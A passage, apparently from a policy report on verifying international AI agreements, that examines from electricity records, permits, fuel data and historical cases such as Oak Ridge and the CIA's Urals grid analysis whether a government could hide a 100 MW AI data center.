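Wartime law would also have weakened the protection against concealment that private ownership normally gives. The Federal Power Act of 1935 let the federal regulator order private companies to generate and deliver electricity during a war. The Espionage Act of 1917 made it a crime to pass defence information to people who weren't entitled to it. The government could therefore have obtained the electricity and punished anyone who talked about it, without asking any company to falsify its meter readings.

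Companies in a market would also have had little to dispute, because the Army paid its bills. With competition, more people in the industry would probably have known that something in Tennessee was using over 200 MW. But they would not have learned why, and Germany and Japan would still have had no access to the companies' records. A foreign verifier would have gained far more from a right to inspect TVA's files than from the presence of ten more power companies.

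### Reading the Urals from a photograph

The Soviet Union classified information about electricity in the Urals, where it had built several of its nuclear plants. It put the closed cities around such plants in dense forest and left them off maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. The CIA knew or suspected where three of the Urals sites were, and wanted to know how much power they used because that would indicate how much bomb material they could make.

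Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, published in the CIA's classified journal in 1967 and released by the agency in 1994, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves worked out how much electricity the Urals nuclear sites used. The CIA's economists were trying to calculate this from the region's electricity balance. Reeves, who had once directed Boston's power supply from a control room, was trying to trace the power lines to each site. Their managers doubted that either method would work.

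In August 1958, Reeves found a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in *Ogonëk*, a Soviet picture magazine. A diagram of the network covered one wall. Tape hid the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges. Nobody Reeves knew in America or Britain could explain the symbols, and even the compass directions were unclear.

Reeves needed one station he could recognise. A long panel in the lower left corner of the photograph had lines arranged like those of the Kama hydroelectric station, whose layout he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications stated that two 220,000-volt lines ran from Kama to a substation at Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from a large power station in the south. He identified several more panels by following those lines across the photograph.

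He then checked his guesses against the observations of British engineers, who had visited two power stations in 1957 and counted eight generators at one and five at the other. The panels Reeves had matched to those stations had eight and five symbols. This suggested he was reading both the map and the symbols correctly.

He needed another three months to be sure of the details and two more to work out what they implied. He recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Camera balloons had also photographed strips of cleared forest under the power lines. A second copy of the *Ogonëk* picture, cropped slightly higher, showed signs of a substation at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the uranium enrichment plant.

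One of Reeves's best clues came from a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals, which described a line running 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk. The length given in the book was correct, but the destination was false.

The symbols could still have misled him. If the dots on the substation panels were transformers, he could estimate the load from the number of transformers. If they were switches, he would have to calculate it from the power stations and the lines connected to them. He chose the second method. In April 1959, he produced these estimates:

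| Site | Purpose | Estimated power | Stated range | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | Uranium enrichment | 1,000 MW | 850–1,150 MW | About 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | Plutonium production | 150 MW | 105–195 MW | None, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Unknown at the time | Up to 100 MW | Not given | Substation layout correct |

In July 1959, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the area. Its pictures confirmed that the dots nearest the lines were switches. They also showed that Nizhnyaya Tura made and stored nuclear weapons, which Reeves could not have known from its power supply. The U-2 didn't measure electricity, so the 10% error is relative to a better-informed estimate, not a meter reading.

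### What the estimate means for a 100 MW load

Reeves's error at Verkh Neyvinsk was about 90 MW, nearly the size of the test load, and his stated margin of error was plus or minus 150 MW. The Soviet Union could have put an unrelated 100 MW plant inside the complex without contradicting his estimate.

Nizhnyaya Tura is a closer match for the test load, and the result there was much weaker. "Up to 100 MW" is an upper limit, so it would also fit a site that used 20 MW. The CIA already knew of a secret complex in the area, so the estimate doesn't show that Reeves could have found a site of that size from the grid alone.

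Verkh Neyvinsk was an easier case because it used so much power. It was supplied by seven 110,000-volt lines and three 220,000-volt lines. In 1961, the CIA used satellite photographs to estimate that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity. This one plant would have used about 15% of that, compared with 1.5% for the test load.

The work was also slow. The line to Verkh Neyvinsk entered service in August 1951, more than seven years before the CIA had a confident estimate. Reeves needed eight months after finding the photograph, even with years of collected reports to draw on. A verifier with modern satellite images could probably map the lines much faster, but a hidden data center might finish its work in only a few months.

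### Why one country hid its load and the other did not

Government ownership can't explain the difference, because governments owned the main suppliers in both cases. TVA is one of the integrated utilities that still serve parts of the United States, so Oak Ridge doesn't contradict the claim about competitive markets. It does show that a democracy with private contractors and a large press could hide the purpose of a load nearly three times the test load throughout a war.

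State ownership may have made this easier. TVA built the first lines into the site at cost plus a one-dollar fee, and no private shareholders had to approve the deal. In the Urals, state control let censors remove electricity data from every Soviet publication, but they did not remove enough. Engineers still needed technical journals, and officials presumably wanted credit for new power stations. Censors who approved articles one at a time, each harmless by itself, could not easily foresee what Reeves would learn from 103 of them together.

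Soviet officials could have made Reeves's work much harder by falsifying the details they published. His method depended on most of the published line lengths and generator counts being true, and Lowenhaupt mentions no invented ones. Reeves's success is good evidence that outsiders can work around withheld information on a centralised grid, but weak evidence that they could overcome deliberate falsification, which is the main worry in an AI agreement.

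War also made a large difference. The CIA learned about the Urals from visiting delegations, interviews with people who had returned from there and photographs taken from balloons. Germany and Japan could not use any of these sources in Tennessee. Grid analysis was still possible during the war, though. The German general staff received two intelligence reports on the Urals network in 1944, and 14 years later they were still the only serious studies of the whole system available to Reeves.

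TVA mentions no German study of its grid like Reeves's study of the Urals. If nobody tried to trace the lines around Oak Ridge, a verifier can learn little from its secrecy about whether a determined analyst would have succeeded. Reeves had the right professional experience, a list of suspected sites and an employer willing to pay for months of work on one problem.

These cases are also unusual. Oak Ridge is famous because the secret held until the bomb was used, and Lowenhaupt wrote about Reeves because a spy plane had shown that Reeves was right. If Reeves had spent eight months on the control-room photograph and reached the wrong answer, there would have been less reason to publish an article about it. Two such cases can't show how often governments succeed in hiding loads, and neither involved a competitive market to compare with a state utility under the same conditions.

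## The United States: market regions, monopoly regions and on-site power

The United States has both markets and monopolies under the same federal laws, so comparing its regions is a fairer test of the claim about markets than comparing two countries. About two-thirds of its electricity goes to regions with an organised wholesale market, where an independent operator dispatches the power stations of competing owners. ERCOT runs the market in Texas, and PJM runs the largest one, which covers Washington, DC and all or part of 13 states. Most of the Southeast has no such market, and Southern Company owns integrated utilities there, including Georgia Power. TVA, the federal company that supplied Oak Ridge during the war, sells power mainly through about 150 city utilities and cooperatives.

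Some places have features of both market and monopoly regions. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and Dominion Energy, an integrated utility, serves much of it. But Dominion belongs to PJM, which dispatches its power stations and settles its purchases. PJM therefore has its own figure for the power that flows into Dominion's area, while Dominion reads the customers' meters.

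### What outsiders can look up

Federal reporting rules cover both market and monopoly regions. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs ten surveys of companies that produce, deliver or sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Power stations report their existing generators and those they plan to start within about ten years. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects hourly output, fuel use and emissions from most fossil-fuel units above 25 MW that sell power. Companies that sell wholesale power report their contracts and transactions to FERC every quarter, although sales within Texas mostly fall outside FERC's authority.

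| Public record | Finest detail | Usual delay | ERCOT and PJM | Southern Company | TVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA grid data | Hourly | An hour or two | Whole system and zones | Whole system | Whole system |
| EIA plant filings | Monthly, by plant | Two to three months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EPA stack monitoring | Hourly, by unit | One to four months | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FERC transaction reports | Each wholesale sale | One to four months | PJM only | Trades with outside companies | Trades with outside companies |
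| Nodal prices | Every five minutes | Minutes | Yes | No | No |
| Connection requests | Projects for generators, mostly totals for customers | Weeks to months | Yes | Partly, through state filings | Partly, through board decisions |
| State rate cases | Sales by class of customer | A year or more | Yes, though often only for the wires | Yes | No, its board sets rates |

An outsider can learn almost as much about Southern Company's generation as about generation in Texas. If one of Southern's gas plants produced an extra 100 MW for the test load, its hourly output and fuel use would normally appear in EPA's data within four months. This access comes from a law that requires publication and depends little on competition.

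More data is available on where power goes in market regions than in monopoly regions. EIA publishes hourly demand for zones within PJM and ERCOT, but only one total each for Southern Company's and TVA's areas. ERCOT also publishes each generator's offers and output after 60 days. The Southeast has no nodal prices. Its utilities have traded spare power through an automated exchange since 2022, but it only matches pairs of buyers and sellers.

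TVA's smaller size partly makes up for this. The test load would add about 0.1% to average demand in PJM and 0.2% in Texas, but a little over 0.5% in TVA's area. In all three areas, a warm afternoon changes demand by far more than the test load would.

An integrated monopoly utility also has to justify its prices to a state commission, where consumer advocates and large industrial customers can demand documents and question its witnesses. These opponents check the sales figure because the utility divides its fixed costs by it, so a lower figure gives a higher price. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, accuses some utilities of combining old, lower sales figures with updated costs to lock in higher rates. If Georgia Power left the test load out of its accounts, it would understate its sales by 876,000 MWh a year, which is the kind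 of error these opponents look for.

A rate case is still a slow and narrow check. Cases can be years apart, and opponents depend on the utility for documents and normally have to promise confidentiality before they see a customer's details. TVA doesn't face even this check, because no state commission regulates its rates.

### Why the test load would not appear by name

None of these datasets shows what an individual customer uses. EIA's annual survey of utilities divides each company's sales into broad classes, such as residential, commercial and industrial. The test load would be too small to notice in Georgia Power's commercial sales, but it would be obvious at a rural cooperative that normally sells 500,000 MWh a year, because it would nearly triple sales. But the cooperative's 2026 figures would probably not appear until autumn 2027.

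Like Texas, other states generally treat a customer's usage as private. Data centers also use contracts to keep information secret. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, complains that their contracts with utilities are often confidential and that landowners and public officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Georgia Power gives its state commission regular reports on the large customers it expects, but withholds their names from the public versions.

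A non-disclosure agreement doesn't allow anyone to supply false figures, and a court or regulator can usually override it. But many commercial data centers arrive under such agreements, so a county official who can't name a new 100 MW customer has no special reason to suspect a secret government project.

Regulators also have little routine reason to measure the site themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, no binding energy standards apply specifically to the operation of private data centers. The report also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW data center directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households. The local water company therefore has records of the site too, but they are much weaker evidence than electricity records, because the same site uses as much electricity as roughly 90,000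 homes.

### EIA's attempts to count data centers

EIA can legally require large energy users to answer its surveys. In early 2024, it used an emergency procedure to start a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency mines without the usual period for public comment. The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued. They called the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey that February, and EIA soon agreed to drop it and destroy the answers it had received.

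The lawsuit both supports and complicates the claim about markets. It shows that private companies can resist the federal government in court and win within weeks, and this ability makes a record-holder independent. But these companies used their independence to keep their power consumption secret. A verifier wants utilities to be able to refuse an order to falsify their records, and the courts that protect them may also protect customers who refuse to report their consumption.

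EIA was more cautious with data centers. In March 2026, it announced three voluntary pilot studies, in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It had identified 196 companies with data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one, so a company could meet this request and still leave out most of its sites. Senators Warren and Hawley wanted a mandatory survey covering hourly, annual and peak consumption, according to a letter published by Warren's office.

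Reports then disagreed about what EIA had promised to do by 30 September 2026. Particle News' *EIA Plans Mandatory Nationwide Survey of Data Center Energy Use* stated that the mandatory survey would be in place by then. Senator Warren's office had announced a survey "following completion of its pilot surveys no later than September 30, 2026", where the date could apply to either the survey or the pilots. In its original letter to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) expected to finish only the pilots by that date, including a second group in at least three more states. It planned to evaluate the results before developing a mandatory survey.

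No mandatory survey began on that date. On 27 November, EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, for data centers with computing equipment designed to use at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year and will accept comments until 26 January 2027. The notice doesn't list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer. EIA says it will conduct the survey in 2027, but the White House budget office still has to approve the form, normally after a second round of comments. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

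Congress may also have required EIA to add computing sites to its annual survey of utilities. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relies on a US legal site, says that Congress passed a bill to do this on 1 December. This would be more useful than surveying data centers alone, because utilities would have to report them too. But a single second-hand report is weak support for a change of that size.

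A foreign verifier would learn very little about the test load from the new survey. EIA plans to publish only totals, under a 2018 law that makes it a crime for its staff to reveal an individual company's answers and bars other agencies from using them for enforcement. One study, cited by Voltgrid News, attributes 82 million MWh to the largest US cloud companies' data centers. The test load's consumption equals about 1% of that, so a national total would not reveal whether the test load was missing.

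An operator hiding a site also has no reason to fill in the form. If it labels the site as a smelter, the site would belong in a different survey, the annual manufacturing survey that EIA (2026) proposed in May. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that Congress require companies to report how much power goes to training and how much to running finished models. Those reports would at least cover the activity itself, but they would come from the company running the site.

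### Registers of large customers

Grid operators now keep their own lists for planning. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 PJM proposed a register of large customers and a plan to cut their power first during shortages. FERC rejected the plan for cutting power on 9 October. It thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Fox 32 Chicago) reports that the register still opened on 12 October. Utilities have to enter customers that use large amounts of power at a single site.

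商傳媒 gives the threshold as 50 MW, half the test load. It also reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability rules for grids across the country, has proposed standards for data centers of at least 50 MW connected to lines above 100,000 volts. Those standards would apply in the Southeast, which PJM's register doesn't cover.

The register is for PJM's planners, and a foreign verifier has no right to see it. Its entries also come from the local utility, so PJM's copy may repeat a false figure. The planning process could become a better check. Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM wants to study new power stations and new large customers together in a one-year review. PJM's engineers would then have their own reasons to know where 100 MW was going, and would notice if a site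 they had studied never appeared in the meter data. The US Energy Department has asked for a similar check, a way to track continuously whether each project starts up or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled" (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

### Power that never reaches the market

A data center with its own power station can avoid most of these records. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted at least 46 data centers, with a combined capacity of 56 GW, that intend to generate their own power. This is about 30% of planned US data center capacity and as much as the average electricity demand of Texas. Most of these sites are still plans, and developers will probably abandon some of them, although *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh*, from the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market advocacy group,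 describes them as already generating their own power.

The government has encouraged this trend. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a pledge to "build, bring, or buy" the generation they need. The Institute for Energy Research reports that nearly half of the power plants under construction in Texas will supply data centers without connecting to a regional grid. A growing share of the state's largest loads may therefore never appear in its market records, which are among the best in the country.

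How much of the load disappears from the records depends on how the data center is connected. Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026) describes co-location, in which the data center connects on the power station's side of the point where the station joins the grid. If a 1,000 MW nuclear station supplied the test load this way, PJM's meter would show 900 MW. The station would still report its full output to EIA, so its reported output would exceed PJM's metered figure by 73,000 MWh a month. A verifier who could see both figures would find the load by subtracting one from the other.

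In a second arrangement, the data center runs its own generators but keeps a grid connection as a backup. Such customers often subtract the power they generate from their consumption and pay for transmission only on the rest. PJM has introduced a 50 MW limit on this subtraction, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). The test load is twice that size, so PJM would have a financial reason to learn its full consumption. In June 2026, FERC exempted some factories that make heat and power together, but an ordinary data center would not qualify.

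A site with no grid connection has no retailer, wires company or system operator, and it affects neither unaccounted-for energy nor nodal prices. EIA's plant surveys apply to power stations connected to the grid, so the site's plant would not have to file. EPA's hourly reporting might not apply either, because the site sells no power and could use turbines below 25 MW.

### Evidence from fuel and equipment

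An off-grid gas plant still needs an air permit in most cases, because its turbines emit nitrogen oxides. The application to the state or county usually gives the number, type and size of the turbines, and the public can often read it. EIA already uses these permits for its State Level Generator Air Permit Inventory Report, and in March 2026 it requested a three-year extension of that report (EIA, 2026). A permit shows how much power a site could generate, but not how much it uses.

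The turbine maker knows what it delivered and usually where. According to the Institute for Energy Research, the data center developer Crusoe placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic for 29 turbines based on jet engines. Each produces about 42 MW, so three could supply the test load. An order for three could pass for a factory's. A government could also avoid ordering large turbines by buying a few hundred smaller generators through several dealers. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, is to have 813 modular generators of this kind.

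Fuel use is harder to disguise because interstate pipelines must post online how much gas they have scheduled for each delivery point each day. A 500 MW plant that uses 8 million Btu of gas per MWh burns 96,000 million Btu a day. At the same efficiency, the test load would need 19,200 million Btu a day, or about 24,000 with simpler, less efficient turbines. Towns burn much more gas in winter than in summer, so a new delivery point that took the same amount every day would look like a power station or a large factory.

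A site could get around this record in several ways. The rule covers interstate pipelines, and in 2011 a federal appeals court struck down FERC's attempt to extend it to large pipelines that stay within one state, of which Texas has many. If a city gas company delivers the fuel, the interstate pipeline may post only the total for the city. A site beside a gas field could burn gas straight from the wells without using a public pipeline.

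### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened a data center called Colossus in a disused Memphis factory in 2024. It wanted more power than the local grid could supply quickly, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. In November 2024, TVA's board approved 150 MW of grid power for the site. The board has to approve any customer above 100 MW, a rule that the test load could avoid by asking for 99.

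In January 2025, xAI applied to the county for a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 MW. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, then obtained aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines and estimated their capacity at about 420 MW. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were running. In April, the group released thermal images showing 33 of the 35 giving off heat. The county approved the 15 turbines in July.

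The application and the photographs differed by about 175 MW, well over the test load. Accurate figures for the site's grid power would not have revealed this, whether they came from TVA and the city's utility or from companies in a competitive market. The evidence came from a group outside the electricity business that needed only an aircraft and a thermal camera. The city's utility also sells gas and water, so in Memphis even a comparison of fuel with electricity might rely on one organisation's records.

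The group knew where to look because xAI had announced the site and residents were complaining about the turbines. A verifier looking for the test load would lack such leads. A government hiding its own data center could also close the airspace, although it could not keep satellites away. Even with these advantages, the group's pictures showed only which turbines were hot, not how many megawatts each produced.

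### Finding sites from permits and satellite images

Epoch AI, a research organisation, looks for large AI data centers more systematically. It starts with company announcements, news reports and local permits, then follows construction in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so Epoch AI can estimate a building's maximum power from the number and size of the cooling units outside it. It compares this estimate with generator permits and company announcements. The estimate can still be far off, because a picture doesn't show how fast the cooling fans turn.

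Epoch AI's public database covered 13 large US sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI estimated that these sites had about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The database has since added sites, but it concentrates on the largest ones, many of which are planned to reach a gigawatt or more. Most of what it omits isn't secret, but an unannounced 100 MW site would be among thousands of ordinary buildings that Epoch AI has had no reason to examine.

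A verifier could reverse the method by collecting every recent permit for more than, say, 50 MW of gas turbines or backup generators, ruling out the sites whose owners it could confirm, and buying satellite images of the rest. This would catch an operator that followed local environmental rules while concealing its purpose, but not one that had not applied for a permit, as xAI had not when its first turbines arrived.

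### What the federal government could suppress

If the US government owned the test load, it could start by removing its own data. EPA could stop publishing stack measurements and FERC could withhold transaction reports, though companies that use the data would protest. EIA has some protection because, by law, its data don't need any other government official's approval, as EIA notes in its announcement of the pilots. But the law doesn't protect the agency's head from dismissal. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, another agency with a tradition of independence, hours after it published weak employment figures.

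Private companies' records are harder for the government to classify. The president can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, but a utility's meter readings normally don't qualify. A secret supply contract could bring some of those readings under government control. FERC and the Energy Department can also designate details of the grid as critical infrastructure information, which exempts those details from disclosure under federal and state public-records laws.

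US securities law normally requires public companies to keep accurate books, but it exempts a company that cooperates with a national security agency on a written directive issued under presidential authority. With such a directive, a listed utility could record the test load's payments under a false description without breaking the accounting rule. The exemption doesn't compel a company to cooperate, and no general law lets the government order a utility to invent meter readings.

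States could resist more openly, because their commissions regulate retail electricity and their agencies issue most air permits. But the president can exempt a federal facility from many air pollution rules for a year at a time, and must report the exemption to Congress. A governor from the opposing party might gladly publish evidence of a secret federal data center, and a newspaper could probably publish it too. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

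TVA has almost none of this protection. The federal government owns it, and no state commission regulates it. The president can dismiss its directors, and in 2025 he removed enough of them to leave the board without a quorum.

### Who would hold evidence of the test load

The number of independent record-holders would depend mainly on where the government put the data center.

| Location and supply | Who would know about the 100 MW | Who could refuse a federal order to lie |
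|---|---|---|
| Texas, from the grid | Wires company, ERCOT, retailer | All three |
| Georgia, from the grid | Georgia Power and its parent, perhaps the state commission | The company, and the commission if it knew |
| TVA area, through a city utility | TVA, city utility | City utility |
| TVA area, directly from TVA | TVA | Nobody |
| Texas, from its own gas turbines | Pipeline company, turbine supplier, state air agency | All three |

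Exposure is more likely in Texas than in Georgia, as the claim about markets predicts. At the illustrative 5% per holder, the yearly chance is 14% in Texas and 5% in Georgia, or about 10% in Georgia if the state commission also knows. The off-grid site in Texas has as many independent holders as the one on the grid, but none of its holders belongs to the electricity market. A private company anywhere in the country that buys gas, leases turbines and needs a permit would leave a similar trail. None of these holders could correct a false label, though, because they know how much power a site uses but not whether it runs AI.

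A government that planned ahead to hide AI computing would avoid Texas and could use federal land instead. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, for private AI data centers. An undeclared building beside a declared one at Oak Ridge would be surrounded by federal land and protected by federal guards. If TVA served the building directly, a federally owned company would also read its meter. The remaining outside evidence would come from the companies that supplied the chips, transformers and cooling equipment, and from satellite images, which would be less useful because observers would already expect to see a data center there.

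## The European Union: separated networks and metered borders

European governments also own large power companies, such as EDF in France and Vattenfall in Sweden. Unlike TVA, neither company controls every record of the electricity in its area, because EU law separates the high-voltage grid from generation and sales. Most member states also exchange power with neighbours, which keep their own meter readings.

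### State owners and separate grids

The EU first let integrated companies keep their grids if they ran them through a separate subsidiary. In 2009, EU lawmakers concluded that this had not worked, because the companies still had a reason to favour their own power stations. *Directive (EU) 2019/944* (2019) now makes ownership unbundling the main rule, so nobody may control both a transmission grid and a company that generates or sells power. If an integrated company already owned the grid in September 2009, it can instead keep the wires and let an independent operator run them, or keep the whole grid company under strict rules about its management.

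A government may own both a power company and the grid if two separate public bodies control them. The Swedish state owns Vattenfall, which generates and sells power, but a government agency, Svenska kraftnät, runs the national grid. Vattenfall owns some of the regional networks, and companies such as Germany's E.ON own others. A 100 MW site could well connect to a regional network, so in E.ON's area a foreign-owned company would read its meter. In Vattenfall's area, or on the national grid, a company or agency of the Swedish state would read it.

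France has less separation. The state has owned all of EDF since 2023, and EDF owns 50.1% of RTE, the transmission operator. EU law allows this because RTE follows strict management rules. It must have its own staff and may not share computer systems or offices with the rest of EDF. Most of its top managers must not have worked elsewhere in the group in the previous three years, and the French energy regulator can object to their appointment or dismissal. EDF would therefore find it hard to alter RTE's meter readings.

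RTE has weaker protection against the government. Its other owners are the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution, and CNP Assurances, an insurer in the same group. The energy minister must also approve the choice of RTE's chief executive. The management rules are meant to stop RTE from favouring EDF's power stations, and they rest on the assumption that the state wants them to work. If the French state owned the test load, it would probably find RTE harder to instruct than a department of EDF, but easier than a private company.

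The directive (European Union, 2024) also requires member states to keep their energy regulators independent. Regulators may not take instructions from the government, and their heads serve fixed terms. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had broken these rules by letting its government decide matters that belonged to the regulator. The European Commission could easily find that interference because it was written into published German law. A secret order would be much harder to challenge. The EU treaties also let a member state withhold information if it thinks disclosure would harm its essential security interests. A state could therefore decline to disclose the test load, but the exemption doesn't allow it to give false figures.

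### What grid operators publish

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 543/2013* requires grid operators to send data to ENTSO-E, their European association, which publishes it free of charge on its Transparency Platform. Most figures cover a bidding zone, an area with a single wholesale price. France is one zone, and Sweden has four.

| Record | Who supplies the figures | Finest public detail | Published |
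|---|---|---|---|
| Total load | Grid operator | Zone, each trading period | Within an hour |
| Output by type of power station | Generators, through the grid operator | Zone, each trading period | Within an hour |
| Output of units of 100 MW or more | Generators, through the grid operator | Each unit, each trading period | After five days |
| Physical flows between zones | Grid operator | Each border, each trading period | Within an hour |
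| Outages at customers of 100 MW or more | The customer, through the grid operator | Zone total | Within an hour |
| Total imbalance | Grid operator | Each balancing period | Within 30 minutes |

These data are better than what most countries publish on generation, but weak on consumption. The regulation defines total load as generation plus imports, minus exports and the power used for storage, so the total includes the test load without showing it separately. In France, the 100 MW would be about 0.2% of average demand.

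The rule on large customers' outages looks more promising because the test load is exactly at the threshold. But a site rated at 99 MW wouldn't have to report, and a data center that runs steadily has few outages. The customer also writes the report, and the public sees only a total for the zone.

National regulators are responsible for making companies comply. The platform must keep data for at least five years and publish time-stamped updates, so a government that altered old figures would probably leave a trace on a website it didn't run. This doesn't help if the operator's original figures were false.

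### What traders and suppliers report

A second set of records comes from REMIT, the EU's law against market abuse in wholesale energy. Companies report their trades to ACER, the EU agency for cooperation between energy regulators. The EU revised REMIT in 2024 and gave ACER power to investigate some cross-border cases itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/256* (2026) then updated the reporting rules. It entered into force on 29 April 2026, but some duties start later, and the old rules apply until then.

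Companies must report standard trades within two working days and most private contracts within ten. The updated rules also cover private supply contracts for any single site that can use at least 600 GWh a year, equivalent to a steady 68 MW. The test load uses 876 GWh, so its supplier would have to report the contract every six months, by the end of January and July. ACER can ask to see the original contract, and the supplier must keep its records for five years.

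ACER would therefore have a report on the supply of one large customer, which no public dataset offers. If the host state later forced the supplier to destroy the contract, a copy would remain abroad. But ACER wouldn't know about the test load if the supplier had never reported it.

The host state could also legally avoid the report. Companies in the same group have to report private trades with each other only if ACER asks, so if EDF supplied a data center owned by one of its subsidiaries, ACER might never receive the contract. Two buildings with separate 50 MW connections might also count as two sites, each below the threshold.

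ACER uses these reports to look for market manipulation. At the end of March 2026, 453 possible REMIT breaches were under review (Mondo Visione, 2026). The test load's operator would pay its bill, so even an accurate report would give ACER's investigators no reason to examine the load. A foreign verifier also has no right to see the reports, which contain commercial secrets.

### How complete the public data are

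In *The ENTSO-E Transparency Platform*, Hirth, Mühlenpfordt and Bulkeley (2018) assessed the platform a few years after it opened, as part of a study for the European Commission, which had heard complaints from users. They tested whether the data were complete and agreed with other sources. According to *ENTSO-E Transparency Platform* (2018), a summary by Neon, the consultancy that did the work, only a third of countries had a complete series for total load, and there were inconsistencies with other sources.

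These gaps were serious because total load is among the simplest figures on the platform. A verifier that treated missing data as a sign of concealment would have suspected two-thirds of the countries.

The data still have problems, although it's hard to tell how much they have improved. Slides by Canaydin, Mascarenhas and Kazmi, apparently from 2025, list missing values, nonsensical values and incompatible sources, but don't give the frequency of each. ENTSO-E has since revised its manual for data providers, and ACER (2025) welcomed the changes. The revisions should make the figures easier to compare, but they can't show that the figures are correct. For now, a verifier could use the platform to notice a change of several hundred megawatts and ask about it, but it would be unwise to accuse a country based on a change of only 100 MW.

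### Two readings of the same line

Imports and exports are the hardest part of a national electricity account for a government to falsify. The operators at each end of a cross-border line normally meter the same electricity, apart from small losses on the line, and they need to agree on the amount because their countries pay for it. A host state could order its operator to report a lower figure, but the neighbour would still have the true one.

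Suppose a country generates 8,000 MW and imports 1,000 MW. The test load starts up and imports rise by 100 MW. The government wants to keep reported consumption at 9,000 MW:

| Account | Generation reported | Imports reported | Imports the neighbours measure | Consumption and losses reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test load | 8,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 9,000 MW |
| Honest account afterwards | 8,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW | 9,100 MW |
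| False import figure | 8,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,100 MW | 9,000 MW |
| False generation figure | 7,900 MW | 1,100 MW | 1,100 MW | 9,000 MW |

Neighbouring operators can detect the false import figure immediately from their own meters, but not the false generation figure. In that account the border reading is true, and the false number is for power stations inside the country, where no foreign operator has a meter.

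Reducing reported generation by 100 MW still takes some work. If the government subtracted it all from one large power station, the station's published output would contradict its owner's payment records. A trader with sensors near the station might also notice. Subtracting the 100 MW from solar output would be safer, because the rules let operators publish estimates for solar and many panels are small.

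The government could also report consumption honestly. The figure would rise from 9,000 to 9,100 MW, which a cold week or a new factory could explain. If domestic power stations supplied the test load, imports wouldn't change. The border meters help a verifier establish how much power a country has, but not who used it.

Border meter readings are most useful for small countries. Luxembourg imports most of its electricity and uses roughly 700 MW on average, so the 100 MW test load would raise its demand by about a seventh, and its neighbours would supply most of the increase. France's net exports averaged about 10,000 MW in 2024. A 100 MW reduction would be 1% of that, spread over several borders. The verifier would have to add up the readings from all of them, because power also passes through France to other countries. Cyprus has no line to another country, so this check can't be used there.

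Neighbours can notice a shortfall of about this size, as happened in early 2018. From mid-January to early March, the area covering Serbia and Kosovo took 113 GWh more from the shared European grid than it had scheduled, an average of slightly under 100 MW. Because nobody made up the shortfall, the grid's frequency fell slightly, and clocks that keep time by it fell almost six minutes behind across much of the continent. Grid operators could identify the area responsible because they knew what each area had scheduled and what had crossed its borders.

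That shortfall came from a political dispute over who should pay for the power, and nobody was trying to hide it. A host state could keep its schedules and border readings in agreement by scheduling and paying for an extra 100 MW of imports.

### False schedules in Germany

Companies that trade or supply power in Germany submit schedules in advance. They must keep their accounts in balance and, as in Texas, pay for any shortfall. On three days in June 2019, companies did not deliver the supply they had promised. The shortage reached several gigawatts, and Germany had to rely on neighbouring countries, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Grid agency sends warning notices after 2019 power grid strains*.

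Mondo Visione's *REMIT Breach* (2021) describes the incentive to sell power that a trader didn't have. On those days, the price of last-minute power on the exchange was higher than what companies paid for being short. A trader that sold 100 MWh it didn't have for €500 per MWh and later paid €300 per MWh for the shortfall would have made €20,000. Other companies included power that wasn't available to them in their generation forecasts.

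Grid operators saw the shortage as it happened, because supply really was too low. Finding out who had caused it took much longer:

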